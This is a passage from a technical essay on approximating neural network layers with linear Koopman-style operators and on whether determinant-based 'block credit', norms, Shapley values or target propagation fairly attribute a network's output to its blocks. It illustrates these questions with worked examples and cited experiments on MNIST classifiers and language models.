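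These results also cast doubt on Aswani and colleagues' suggestion that the loss of accuracy can measure a layer's complexity. Without delays, replacing the last hidden layer of the MNIST network reduces accuracy far more than replacing the first, so the last layer would count as much more complex. With delays, the order reverses. The layers are the same in both cases, so at least part of the difference comes from how well the chosen observables suit each layer.

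Sugishita and colleagues replaced all the nonlinear layers of an MNIST classifier at once. Their network has five middle layers of 20 units, and only the last four apply a ReLU. They ran the trained network on the 58,052 training images that it classified correctly, recorded the outputs of the first and fifth middle layers, and fitted one matrix from functions of the first layer's outputs to the fifth layer's outputs. Their simplest list has 21 functions, the 20 values and a constant. The second-order list adds all squares and products of two values, and the third-order list adds products of three. They also tried radial basis functions, each of which is largest at a chosen point and falls off with distance from it.

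| Functions of the state | Number | Accuracy | Average error in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 21 | 79.71% | 6.62 |
| Second order | 231 | 93.54% | 3.23 |
| Radial basis functions | 231 | 94.69% | 2.38 |
| Third order | 1,771 | 95.67% | 2.00 |
| Radial basis functions | 1,771 | 96.01% | 1.32 |
| Original network | – | 95.62% | 0 |

The first row is the most relevant to block credit. The network's first middle layer and its output layer have no activation function, so this replacement makes the classifier a single affine map from pixels to digit scores. This is the form of Liang and colleagues' composite operator, with an intercept added. Fitting each layer separately and multiplying the matrices also gives a single linear map, so it could not have achieved a lower squared error on the fitted states than the first-order fit, which is the best such map. An accuracy of 80% is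 far better than guessing among ten digits, but the classifier now gets about a fifth of the images wrong, compared with less than a twentieth before.

However, high accuracy doesn't show that a matrix reproduces the layers. With 1,771 functions, the modified network did as well as the original or slightly better, even though its predicted states were still wrong. Sugishita and colleagues explain that a classifier's answer depends only on which output is largest, so many errors in the middle of the network don't affect it. As they gradually added functions, accuracy levelled off while errors in the state remained. The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images.

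Neither experiment tests a composite operator as Liang and colleagues define it. Aswani and colleagues leave the other layers intact, so an error in one matrix passes through the network's original layers instead of more matrices. Sugishita and colleagues fit all the nonlinear layers together, so there is only one local error and no accumulation across layers.

### Transformers and the residual stream

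In a transformer, the natural states are the vectors in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's states from the previous layer's. They subtract the average from both sets of states and scale each set to unit size. If the scaled states form the rows of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, the linearity score is

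$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde XA - \tilde Y\rVert_F^2 .$$

A score of 1 means some linear map with an intercept fits perfectly, and a score of 0 means no such map does better than always predicting the average. The scores were close to 1 in all the language models tested, including GPT, OPT and Llama models, with a headline value of 0.99.

Because the score uses squared errors, a score of 0.99 still means a typical error of about 10% of the typical size of the centred states. A high score can also come from the residual connection alone. Suppose a layer adds to its input a vector one-tenth as long, in a direction that no linear map can predict. If the input variance is 1, the output variance is 1.01, of which 0.01 is unpredictable. The identity matrix, which ignores the layer's contribution, then scores $1-0.01/1.01\approx0.99$.

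Razzhigaev and colleagues found evidence of this effect. Linearity fell significantly when they subtracted the previous state and scored only what each layer adds. They attribute the high original scores partly to the small size of the layers' contributions. The lower score is more relevant for scoring a layer, because earlier layers produced the state it receives.

The average can also hide large errors on particular inputs. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of tokens for which the linear prediction was much worse than usual. They suggest that rare features on a few tokens may strongly influence the model's behaviour, but they did not test this directly. Training also changes how linear the layers are. The average linearity score for the full states fell during pretraining, and the score for the layers' own contributions rose during fine-tuning on all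 four tasks they tried.

*Measuring the update itself.* One way to avoid rewarding the identity matrix is to compare the fitting error with the size of the layer's update. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, do this with a separate DMD operator for each layer. They subtract the averages, rescale the states and compute

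$$\eta = \frac{\lVert Y-KX\rVert_F}{\lVert Y-X\rVert_F},$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. In the example above $\eta$ is about 1, since the best linear map does hardly better than leaving the state unchanged. The ratio has its own weakness, because it can be large even for a tiny error if the layer changes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore use it mainly to identify unreliable fits. Their aim is to predict, before training starts, whether a transformer's training will become unstable.

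In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) took on the more demanding task of fitting a single operator to all the layers of a model. They did this separately for each of 57 exam subjects, using 100 questions per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the operator predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 18% of that state's length. On five subjects, the operator's error was 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. The operator's error was therefore about 0.78 times the error of predicting no change, so much of each update remains unexplained. A separate operator for each layer could fit better, since the shared one has to average over layers that do different things.

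Kayal and Dashti report that the operator explained $-4\%$, 35% and 48% of the variance for the first three steps, about 99% for most of the layers after that, and 73% for the last step. A negative figure means that predicting zero everywhere would have worked better. They do not subtract the average state, so a component that all states share also counts as explained variance. The pattern was similar in seven Qwen and Llama models.

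The poor fit at the start is especially harmful in a composite operator, because every later matrix acts on the first layer's error. The smaller errors from the middle layers, where the fit is good, could also add up to a large one. Suppose each of 30 layers adds an error 10% as long as the state, and later matrices do not change that error's length. The total error is three times the state's length if the errors all point the same way, and $\sqrt{30}\times10\%$, or about 55%, of its length if they are at right angles to one another. Kayal and Dashti predict each state from the true previous one, so their figures do not include this accumulation.

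### Replacing attention layers

A direct test is to install the matrices in a language model and see what it can still do. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, did this to make models faster. They ran a model on 256 text samples and recorded the inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ of each attention layer. The best linear map with an intercept is then $Y \approx WX+b$, with

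$$W = C_{YX}C_{XX}^{-1},\qquad b = \mathbb{E}[Y]-W\,\mathbb{E}[X],$$

where $C_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $C_{YX}$ contains the covariances between outputs and inputs. This is least squares on data with the averages subtracted.

To decide which layers to replace, they compute canonical correlations $\rho_i$, the correlations between matched pairs of linear combinations of the inputs and of the outputs. If the input and output vectors have the same length $h$, then

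$$\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{total variance of } Y} \le \sum_{i=1}^{h}(1-\rho_i^2).$$

Erdogan and colleagues replace the layers with the smallest bounds. The bound helps to rank layers but can be useless as an estimate of the error. With 4,096 dimensions and every correlation at 0.99, the bound is about 82, although the error can't exceed 1, the value for always predicting the average.

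They tested Mistral-7B on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, where the original model averages 70.2. The table compares replacing layers with linear maps to deleting them with an earlier method, DROP. It covers both attention layers alone and whole transformer layers, which also contain an MLP.

| Number replaced or deleted | Attention, linear | Attention, deleted | Whole layer, linear | Whole layer, deleted |
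|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49.4 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | – | – |

The small losses in the first two rows are weak evidence that one matrix can stand in for an attention layer. Deleting eight attention layers lowers the score by less than one point, so these benchmarks hardly depend on what those layers do. The later rows are more informative. Deleting 16 attention layers lowers the score by 17.3 points, while replacing them with linear maps lowers it by 11.4, so the replacements preserve about a third of what deletion destroys. The share is similar for 12 whole layers. The comparison is imperfect because DROP selects layers by its own criterion, so the two methods may not act on the same layers.

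The drop in performance also varies greatly between tasks. With 16 linear attention layers, the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 82.1 to 76.4. The score on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Kayal and Dashti also used, fell from 65.3 to 33.0. Anyone who calls a layer "nearly linear" therefore needs to specify the inputs and the behaviour.

Erdogan and colleagues apply the same matrix to each token's vector separately, so a replaced attention layer no longer moves information between tokens. If the model still performs well, that movement was not essential to the task. A frozen operator still moves information between tokens because it includes the attention weights for the current text.

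### Reducing the error

The simplest improvement is an intercept. With the extra coordinate that always equals 1, the matrices of two affine blocks still multiply to give another of the same form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}K_2&b_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}K_1&b_1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}K_2K_1&K_2b_1+b_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding an intercept takes almost no extra computation and never makes the best fit to the data worse, but it can change a block's score completely. Suppose a block receives 1, 2 and 3 and always outputs 10. Without an intercept, the fitted slope is $60/14\approx4.29$. With one, the slope is 0 and the intercept is 10. The determinant of the larger matrix that includes the intercept equals the determinant of $K$ alone, so the block's score falls from 4.29 to 0 even though the block hasn't changed. Zero is a reasonable score for how much the block passes on from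 its input, but the block still supplies the entire output.

Richer observables can remove much more of the error, as the results with delays and higher-order functions show, but their number grows quickly. The second-order list has 231 entries for 20 units. For the 2,048-dimensional states of Qwen2.5-3B, it would have about 2.1 million, and a square matrix acting on them would have more than four trillion entries. Sugishita and colleagues used a compressed format called a tensor train for an even larger list, in which each of the 20 values can appear with powers up to 4. The compressed matrix needed about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with about $7.2\times10^{19}$ if stored directly. The method is practical only for small networks so far. With powers up to 3, a single prediction took about 0.7 seconds.

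Adding observables does not always improve the fit either. Kayal and Dashti tried DMD with a kernel, which implicitly uses a very large set of nonlinear observables. Its best average error was 64%, compared with 19% for the plain linear version on the same five subjects.

We can train a network to find the functions instead of choosing them by hand. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (2023) contrasts DMD with a Koopman autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns the state into a new vector, a matrix that advances the vector by one step, and a decoder that turns the result back into a state. The matrix is usually still an approximation because, as *Physics-Informed Koopman Network* (2022) notes, there is most often no finite set of observables that a Koopman operator maps exactly into combinations of themselves.

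Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, applied this approach to the layers of trained classifiers. They treated the states at successive layers as a trajectory and trained an autoencoder to predict how the network transforms its input into its output. They made this surrogate model unlearn a chosen class in the Yin-Yang and MNIST tasks by editing its linear part. So the matrices in such a model can be useful for editing it, even if their entries do not correspond to the original network's units.

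That lack of correspondence makes credit much harder to assign. In the space of raw states, an entry of $K$ connects one input unit to one output unit. In a second-order fit, an entry might instead connect the product of units 5 and 9 to an output, and the matrix doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. A learned encoder can mix every unit into every observable. We can also change the coordinates of the encoded vector and adjust the matrix and decoder to match, which changes the matrix's entries but none of the predictions.

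In the extreme case, the observables include the block's own output $f(x)$. A matrix can then reproduce the block perfectly by selecting that entry and ignoring the rest:

$$f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fit has no error, and the matrix is the same for every block with outputs of that size, so it contains no information about what the block does. Practical methods don't go nearly this far, but the more of the block's computation the observables perform, the less we can learn about the block from the matrix.

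Another option is to keep the raw states and use several matrices, each for a different region of the input space. The regimes in *REALM* are one version of this idea, and Kayal and Dashti's operators for separate subjects are a rougher one. Each matrix remains readable, but a block now has several scores that have to be combined somehow. Ten blocks with four regions each also allow up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, composite operators, although real inputs may use only a few of them. If the regions are made small enough, each input has its own matrix, as in Golden's method.

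Finally, we can build models in which the linear steps compose exactly. In an autoencoder with linear dynamics, advancing the encoded state by $p$ steps means multiplying by $K^p$. *Physics-Informed Koopman Network* describes training that penalises errors over several steps at once,

$$\lVert \phi(x_{n+p}) - K^p\phi(x_n)\rVert,$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. This makes accumulated errors part of what training reduces, whereas an ordinary DMD fit considers only one step at a time. Heinsen's routing layers, with their composable credit matrices, are another example of building this in from the start. For a network that already exists, the analyst has to train a surrogate, as Aswani and Jabari do, and then check how closely it follows the original. The linear steps inside the surrogate compose without error, but its encoder and decoder are still nonlinear and have no matrix to score.

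## Whether a score for one factor measures its share of the product

Even if every matrix matched its block perfectly, we would still have to divide the product among its factors. Two diagonal blocks are enough to show the difficulty:

$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2K_1=\begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first block maps the input $(1,1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$, and the second maps that to $(20, 0.2)$. If the task depends only on the first output coordinate, the first block seems to matter more, because it multiplies that coordinate by 10 and the second by only 2. But the first block's determinant is $10\times0.1=1$ and the second's is 4, so the block credit of Liang and colleagues is higher for the second.

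### The case for the determinant

The best argument for the determinant is that no other score of a matrix adds up. Suppose a score $s$ assigns a number to every invertible $n\times n$ matrix, changes continuously with the entries, and satisfies

$$s(AB)=s(A)+s(B),$$

so that the blocks' scores always sum to the score of the composite operator. Then $s$ is a constant multiple of $\log|\det|$.

The proof starts with the identity matrix. Since $I\cdot I=I$, its score must be 0, and therefore $s(A^{-1})=-s(A)$. It follows that any matrix of the form $ABA^{-1}B^{-1}$, known as a commutator, also scores 0. Shears, which slide space parallel to a fixed direction, are commutators. For example,

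$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gaussian elimination also multiplies a matrix by shears, each of which adds a multiple of one row to another. It can turn any invertible matrix $A$ into a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1 except the last, $d$. Shears don't change the determinant, so $d=\det A$. They don't change the score either, so $s(A)$ depends only on $d$ and can be written as $h(d)$, where $h(de)=h(d)+h(e)$. Because $(-1)(-1)=1$, $h(-1)$ is 0 and the sign of $d$ makes no difference. The only continuous functions that turn multiplication of positive numbers into addition are multiples of the logarithm.

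Casselman's *Determinants* (2022) gives a short proof of the matrix part and cites the standard sources, Jean Dieudonné's 1943 article and Emil Artin's book *Geometric Algebra*. In group-theoretic terms, the result is that the commutator subgroup of the invertible real matrices (all the products of commutators) is the set of matrices with determinant 1. According to the online reference Groupprops, in *Derived subgroup of general linear group is special linear group*, the same holds over every field, except for $2\times2$ matrices over the field with two elements.

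A score that multiplies along the chain is subject to nearly the same restriction. In *The Quaternionic Determinant*, Cohen and De Leo find that for matrices of quaternions, which extend the complex numbers, the non-constant, non-negative scores of this kind are the powers of a single determinant. That determinant equals $|\det|$ on complex matrices. Requiring a score to multiply therefore doesn't settle whether to use $|\det K_i|$ or $|\det K_i|^n$, the choice that arose when Liang and colleagues dropped the power $n$. The power cancels if we take logarithms and divide by the total.

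However, the resulting shares can be odd. They are 0% and 100% in the diagonal example. For the earlier pair of blocks with determinants 3 and 0.5, they are about 271% and −171%, because the second block undoes part of the first one's expansion. If the whole chain preserves volume, the total is 0 and the shares are undefined.

### What an additive score leaves out

If a product's score is the sum of its factors' scores, a rotation must score 0. For example, four quarter turns return every vector to where it started, so their scores sum to 0 and each quarter turn scores 0. A block that swaps two coordinates also scores 0, because swapping twice changes nothing.

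Inserting such a swap between $K_1$ and $K_2$ changes the output from $(20,0.2)$ to $(0.2,20)$. If the two coordinates are a classifier's outputs for two classes, the network now picks the other class, even though the swap has the same score as a block that does nothing. If we insert the swap before $K_1$ instead, the output for the input $(1,1)$ stays at $(20,0.2)$, although the three matrices and their scores are the same as before.

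Any additive score ignores position, because $s(A)+s(B)$ is the same in either order. That is reasonable for volume, but a block's effect on a particular output usually depends on what comes before and after it.

The determinant also treats all directions alike, regardless of which ones the task uses. The first block in the example makes the first coordinate ten times larger and the second ten times smaller, and these effects cancel in the determinant. In wide blocks, the irrelevant directions can dominate the determinant. If a block with 100 units enlarges the one direction that matters tenfold and shrinks the other 99 by 10% each, its determinant is $10\times0.9^{99}$, or about 0.0003, compared with 1 for a block that changes nothing.

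*Norms.* We can avoid this cancellation by giving up exact additivity and scoring each block by its norm, which is its largest singular value. In the example, the first block then scores 10 and the second scores 2. But the product of the blocks' norms is only an upper limit on the norm of the chain. If $K_1$ came before a diagonal block with entries 0.1 and 10, each would have a norm of 10, yet together they would leave every vector unchanged. A block's norm is also the most it can stretch any input, and it may stretch the actual input much less. For example, $K_1$ shrinks $(0,1)$ to a tenth of its length.

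Measuring the vector that the block actually receives fixes this. If $x_i$ is the vector after block $i$, then

$$\log\frac{\lVert x_m\rVert}{\lVert x_0\rVert}=\sum_{i=1}^m\log\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert}{\lVert x_{i-1}\rVert}.$$

In the example, the first block makes the vector about 7.07 times longer and the second doubles it, so their shares of the logarithm of the total increase in length are 74% and 26%. These scores depend on the input and on the block's position, so they can add up without contradicting the uniqueness result, which covers only scores that depend on the matrix alone. Rotations still score 0, because they preserve length.

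### Blocks that change width or flatten a direction

The uniqueness argument requires invertible square matrices, but each of the four blocks in Liang and colleagues' fully connected test network changes width. For such blocks, the credit is the generalised determinant, $\sqrt{\det(M^{\mathsf T}M)}$ or $\sqrt{\det(MM^{\mathsf T})}$. *Rectangular maximum-volume submatrices and their applications* (2015) shows that this is the product of the singular values and interprets it as a volume. It is a sensible score for one matrix, but the score of a product need not equal the product of the scores. In the earlier example, the row $(1,0)$ and the column $(0,1)^{\mathsf T}$ each scored 1 but had a product of 0, because the column puts its input on the second axis and the row keeps only the first.

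The formula that replaces the product rule is the Cauchy–Binet formula, which *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics* (2025) sets out in full. If $A$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then

$$\det(AB)=\sum_{G}\det(A_G)\,\det(B_G),$$

where $G$ runs over all ways of choosing $n$ of the $m$ middle dimensions, $A_G$ keeps those columns of $A$, and $B_G$ keeps those rows of $B$. The sum is a dot product of two lists of determinants. Applying the formula to $AA^{\mathsf T}$ and $B^{\mathsf T}B$ shows that the volume factors of $A$ and $B$ are the lengths of these lists. A dot product equals the product of the lengths only if the lists point the same way (or opposite ways), and is smaller otherwise. For instance, the row $(3,4)$ has length 5 and the column $(2,1)^{\mathsf T}$ has length about 2.24. Their scores multiply to about 11.2, but the product of the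 matrices is 10. How well the blocks fit together matters, and neither block's score can include it.

A chain that only narrows has a similar problem. Suppose a square block doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 5, and the next block keeps only the first coordinate. The blocks get credits of 10 and 1, but the volume factor of the pair is 2, because the first block is credited for stretching a direction that the second block discards.

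A better formula can't restore the product rule. Suppose a non-negative score $F$ covers matrices of every shape, scores each product as the product of its factors' scores, and gives multiplication by 1 a score of 1. Let $r=(1,0)$, $e_1=(1,0)^{\mathsf T}$ and $e_2=(0,1)^{\mathsf T}$. Since $re_1=1$, we have $F(r)F(e_1)=1$. Swapping the two coordinates turns $e_1$ into $e_2$, and the swap must score 1 because doing it twice changes nothing. So $F(e_2)=F(e_1)$ and $F(re_2)=1$. But $re_2=0$, so $F$ gives multiplication by 0 the same score as multiplication by 1.

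Square blocks that flatten a direction cause another problem. For example, a unit that never switches on gives its block a row of zeros and a determinant of 0. Liang and colleagues then use the pseudo-determinant, which is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. Knill (2013), in *Cauchy-Binet for Pseudo-Determinants*, points out that it is discontinuous and that the pseudo-determinant of a product generally differs from the product of the pseudo-determinants. Lowering the 0.1 in $K_1$ to 0.0001 reduces the block's credit from 1 to 0.001, but lowering it further to exactly 0 raises the credit to 10, above the second block's 4, while barely changing the output.

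The pseudo-determinant isn't always a volume factor either. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

moves the second coordinate into the first position and discards the first. Both its eigenvalues are 0, so there are none left to multiply. Knill sets the result to 1 in such cases, which happens to match the matrix's one non-zero singular value. If we replace the 1 in the matrix with 5, the matrix makes vectors along the second axis five times longer, but the eigenvalues and the score stay the same. For symmetric matrices, the absolute eigenvalues equal the singular values and the problem does not arise. Multiplying the non-zero singular values instead would give the correct volume factor for every matrix, but the score would still jump when a singular value reaches 0.

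### Dividing the joint term

Scores based on changing the blocks measure the effect on the output that matters for the task. Suppose we replace one block at a time with the identity, so that it passes on its input unchanged. Without $K_1$, the first coordinate is 2 instead of 20, a loss of 18. Without $K_2$, it is 10, a loss of 10. The first block now ranks higher, but the losses add up to 28, which is more than the whole output. Only 19 of the 20 can be divided between the blocks, because the output would still be 1 if both were replaced with the identity.

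The path expansion shows where the excess comes from. If we write each block as the identity plus a change, the first coordinate is

$$(1+9)(1+1)=1+9+1+9.$$

The terms belong to the input alone, the first block alone, the second block alone, and both blocks together. Removing either block also removes the joint term, so the losses of $9+9=18$ and $1+9=10$ both include it.

Shapley values count it once. If we add $K_1$ first, the coordinate rises from 1 to 10, and adding $K_2$ then raises it to 20. In the other order, it rises to 2 and then to 20. The averages are

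$$\phi_1=\frac{9+18}{2}=13.5,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{10+1}{2}=5.5,$$

which add up to 19. Each block gets its own term plus half the joint term. In a longer chain, the same rule divides each path's term equally among the blocks it passes through, since removing any one of them destroys the whole term.

Other ways of dividing the joint term also give scores that add up to 19. If we credit each block with the change it makes when the network runs, the first gets 9 and the second gets 10, because the whole joint term goes to the later block. This is the usual way to read contributions from a residual stream, and it reverses the ranking. If we divide the joint term in proportion to the blocks' separate terms, they get 17.1 and 1.9. The computation doesn't determine which rule to use. The equal split has the support of the symmetry condition for Shapley values, and the split in running order has the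 advantage of matching the sequence in which the network computes.

The scores depend as much on the baseline as on the attribution rule. Zeroing either block reduces the product from 20 to 0, while each block's Shapley value is 10 with a baseline of zero. In a chain without skip connections, zeroing any block cuts off everything before it, so zeroing cannot rank whole blocks.

### Rescaling one block and the next

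Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, rely on the fact that, for any positive number $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

If we multiply one layer's weights and biases by $c$ and divide the next layer's weights by $c$, the network gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues used this to criticise the idea that networks generalise well when their loss changes little around the trained weights. They showed that this rescaling can make a network score much worse on standard measures of flatness.

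Block credit has the same weakness. If both blocks have $n$ inputs and outputs, rescaling multiplies the first block's credit by $c^n$ and the second's by $c^{-n}$. With $c=2$ and $n=10$, the first credit becomes 1,024 times larger and the second 1,024 times smaller. In a longer chain, we can give the blocks any positive credits with the same product by choosing a factor at each boundary, so the network's function does not determine how the blocks rank.

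In the diagonal example, we can put a ReLU between the blocks without changing the output, because every value is positive. With $c=2$, the first block becomes a matrix with 20 and 0.2 on the diagonal, and the second becomes the identity. The table lists both blocks' scores in each version.

| Score | Original | Rescaled | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 | Change in volume over all directions |
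| Largest singular value | 10 and 2 | 20 and 1 | The most a block can lengthen any vector |
| Growth in length | 7.07 and 2 | 14.14 and 1 | How much the block lengthens the vector it receives |
| Change in running order | 9 and 10 | 19 and 0 | How much the first coordinate changes as the block runs |
| Replacement by the identity | 18 and 10 | 19 and 0 | Loss if the block passes on its input unchanged |
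| Shapley value, identity baseline | 13.5 and 5.5 | 19 and 0 | Average effect of adding the block to an identity network |
| Zeroing | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | Loss if the block passes on nothing |

Only zeroing gives the same scores for both versions, and it gives the two blocks equal scores. If a chain multiplies a positive number by 10 and then by 2, we can rescale it to multiply by 2 and then by 10, so a score that is the same for all networks with the same function can't depend on which factor is larger. We can also rescale each unit separately. If we multiply the first hidden unit by 0.1 and the second by 10, and adjust the next block to compensate, the first block becomes the identity and the second equals the whole product.

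Norms have a milder form of the same problem, because rescaling multiplies them by $c$ and $1/c$ rather than $c^n$ and $1/c^n$. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) notes that the ordinary distance between two sets of weights can grow without limit under rescaling, and instead uses measures based on paths through the network. Along a path, $c$ and $1/c$ cancel, as in $10\times2=20\times1$. But a path passes through both blocks, so its product does not determine either block's share.

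Other changes that preserve the function can also affect block credit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several, including adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Suppose we add such a unit to the example, with incoming weights of 0 and 1. The first block's credit rises from 1 to about 10.05 and the second's stays at 4, so the ranking reverses even though the unit has no effect on the output.

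### When the objection matters

Block credit is supposed to describe a block's part in the network's function, which rescaling leaves unchanged. One could argue that a useful score can still differ between equivalent networks, because a trained network has particular weights and so its determinants have definite values. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) takes this position on measures meant to predict generalisation, treating invariance to rescaling as desirable but not necessary, partly because rescaling is only one source of ambiguity. Such a measure can be shown to be useful if it predicts test accuracy across many trained networks, but block credit has no comparable record.

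Repair gives a better reason to care about particular weights, because the size of a patch depends on their scale. To raise the output in the example from 20 to 22, we can add 1 to the first block's factor of 10 or 0.2 to the second block's factor of 2. In the rescaled network, the required changes are 2 and 0.1. The smaller change is in the second block both times, but the determinant gives more credit to the second block in the original network and to the first after rescaling. A high credit therefore doesn't reliably show where the smallest patch is.

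Units within one layer are easier to compare. Asiaee (2026) argues in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* that a method for removing units should make the same choice in any two ReLU networks that compute the same function. He tested variance-based pruning, which removes the units whose activations vary least, on networks rescaled by factors between 0.01 and 100. The sets of units it kept had an overlap of 0.35 (units in both sets divided by units in either), compared with about one third for random sets.

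His alternative multiplies the variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights. A unit with variance 1 and outgoing weights of length 3 scores 9. Doubling its activation and halving its outgoing weights gives $4\times1.5^2$, which is still 9. The score kept the same units in every version. This works because units in the same layer add their effects, so the score can combine a unit's activity with how strongly the next layer weights it. Successive blocks multiply their effects, and a block's score that included the next block would no longer separate the two. The practical benefit may also be small. When Asiaee pruned part of a small vision transformer and trained it further, every method, including random removal, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy of 84.62%.

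Residual connections remove much of the ambiguity for whole blocks. In a block that computes $x+g(x)$, the input $x$ always has a coefficient of 1, so we generally can't double the block's output by rescaling the weights inside $g$. We can still rescale two successive layers within $g$, but this changes neither the block's function nor its score. The identity is also a natural baseline, because it is what remains when we remove $g$. Losses of 18 and 10 would then reflect a real difference between two blocks, although we would still have to choose how to divide the joint term.

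## Whether linear contributions predict what happens when a component is removed

In a network whose blocks are all linear, contributions can predict the effect of an ablation exactly if they include the component's effect through later blocks. In the earlier residual example, the first block's contribution was 0.5 and its causal effect was 1. The second block doubles its input, so including the effect through that block makes the first block's contribution $0.5\times2=1$, which matches its causal effect.

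Nonlinear blocks add an error that this correction can't remove. Suppose a head attends to a word with weight $w$, the word's value is $v$, the other words have a value of 0, and an earlier component affects both $w$ and $v$. If removing that component changes them to $w'$ and $v'$, the head's output falls by

$$wv-w'v' = w(v-v') + (w-w')\,v'.$$

A frozen operator predicts only the effect of the change in the value, because it holds the weight fixed. If the component raises the value from 3 to 5 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, removing it lowers the output, their product, from 4 to 1.5. With the weight frozen at 0.8, the operator predicts a drop of 1.6 instead of 2.5, missing 0.9. Only experiments can show how much the missing part matters in trained models.

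### Sending the target backward

The method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, LTP for short, scores every component of a language model at once, including its effects through later layers. A word's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector $t$ for that word. If the last block has the frozen matrix $I+A$ and receives $x$, then

$$\big((I+A)x\big)\cdot t = x\cdot\big((I+A)^{\mathsf T}t\big).$$

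The vector $(I+A)^{\mathsf T}t$ is the effective target just before that block. LTP repeats this step for each block back to the input, and a component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target where the component writes. In the residual example, the effective target is 1 at the output and 2 before the second block, so the first block's output of 0.5 gets a score of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

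Golden's method uses only frozen matrices, so it sends the target through the attention values and the value branch of each MLP. LTP also sends part of the target through the computations that Golden's method freezes. In a gated MLP, half goes through each branch, which is the equal split from the earlier comparison of exact maps. In an attention head, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. LTP uses the derivative of the softmax for the queries and keys, so it combines frozen operators with gradients.

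With this mixture, the scores no longer sum exactly to the logit. The paper reports that the softmax step loses about 2.3% of the score per layer. At the input, the summed scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size. The scores may still rank components well, but we can't read them as shares of the output.

To test the rankings, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* removes heads and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B in order of score, or removes them all and restores the highest-scoring ones first. The figures below summarise the probability of the correct answer over the whole process, scaled so that the original level is 100. A good ranking should give a low figure for removal and a high one for restoration. In the second task, the model has to name the person who receives something.

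| Ranking | Facts, removal | Facts, restoration | Names, removal | Names, restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.77 | 27.55 | 21.85 | 27.54 |
| Gradient | 0.28 | 27.62 | 0.00 | 30.95 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 81.39 | 0.00 | 84.39 |
| Size of heads' activations | 0.66 | 93.43 | 0.15 | 93.07 |
| LTP | 0.00 | 123.50 | 0.00 | 86.87 |

Removal tests hardly distinguish the methods. Even the plain gradient finds components whose removal destroys the model's answer, although its ranking is almost useless for restoring that answer. Evidence from removal alone is weak because a model is easy to break.

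Restoration separates them much better, but it doesn't quite measure accuracy. LTP can score above 100 because it restores components that support the answer before those that oppose it, which raises the answer's probability above its original level. On the names task, the probability rises above 140% of that level, then falls as the opposing components return. This result is desirable when looking for components that support an answer, but it doesn't show that the contribution scores reproduce the balance between supporting and opposing components in the intact model.

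On the names task, ranking heads by the size of their activations also beats LTP, and it requires no decomposition. The paper attributes LTP's lower score partly to approximation errors and partly to its use of logits instead of probabilities. If two candidate words have logits of 3 and 2, the first has a probability of 73%. A head that lowers the second logit to 0 raises this to 95%, but tracing only the first word's logit misses this effect.

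The paper also compares LTP with activation patching by scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B both ways on 200 names prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.80, and 14 of the 20 heads that LTP ranks highest are also in patching's top 20. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. These are good results for a method that needs no separate run for each head.

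The rank correlation over all the heads is only 0.39. The paper's explanation is that about 900 of them have almost no effect when patched, so tiny differences determine their order. This is plausible, since among the heads that do have an effect, the rank correlation is 0.905 and the signs always agree. But we need the patching results to know which heads to keep in the comparison. Someone with only the LTP scores would find 14 of the 20 most important heads.

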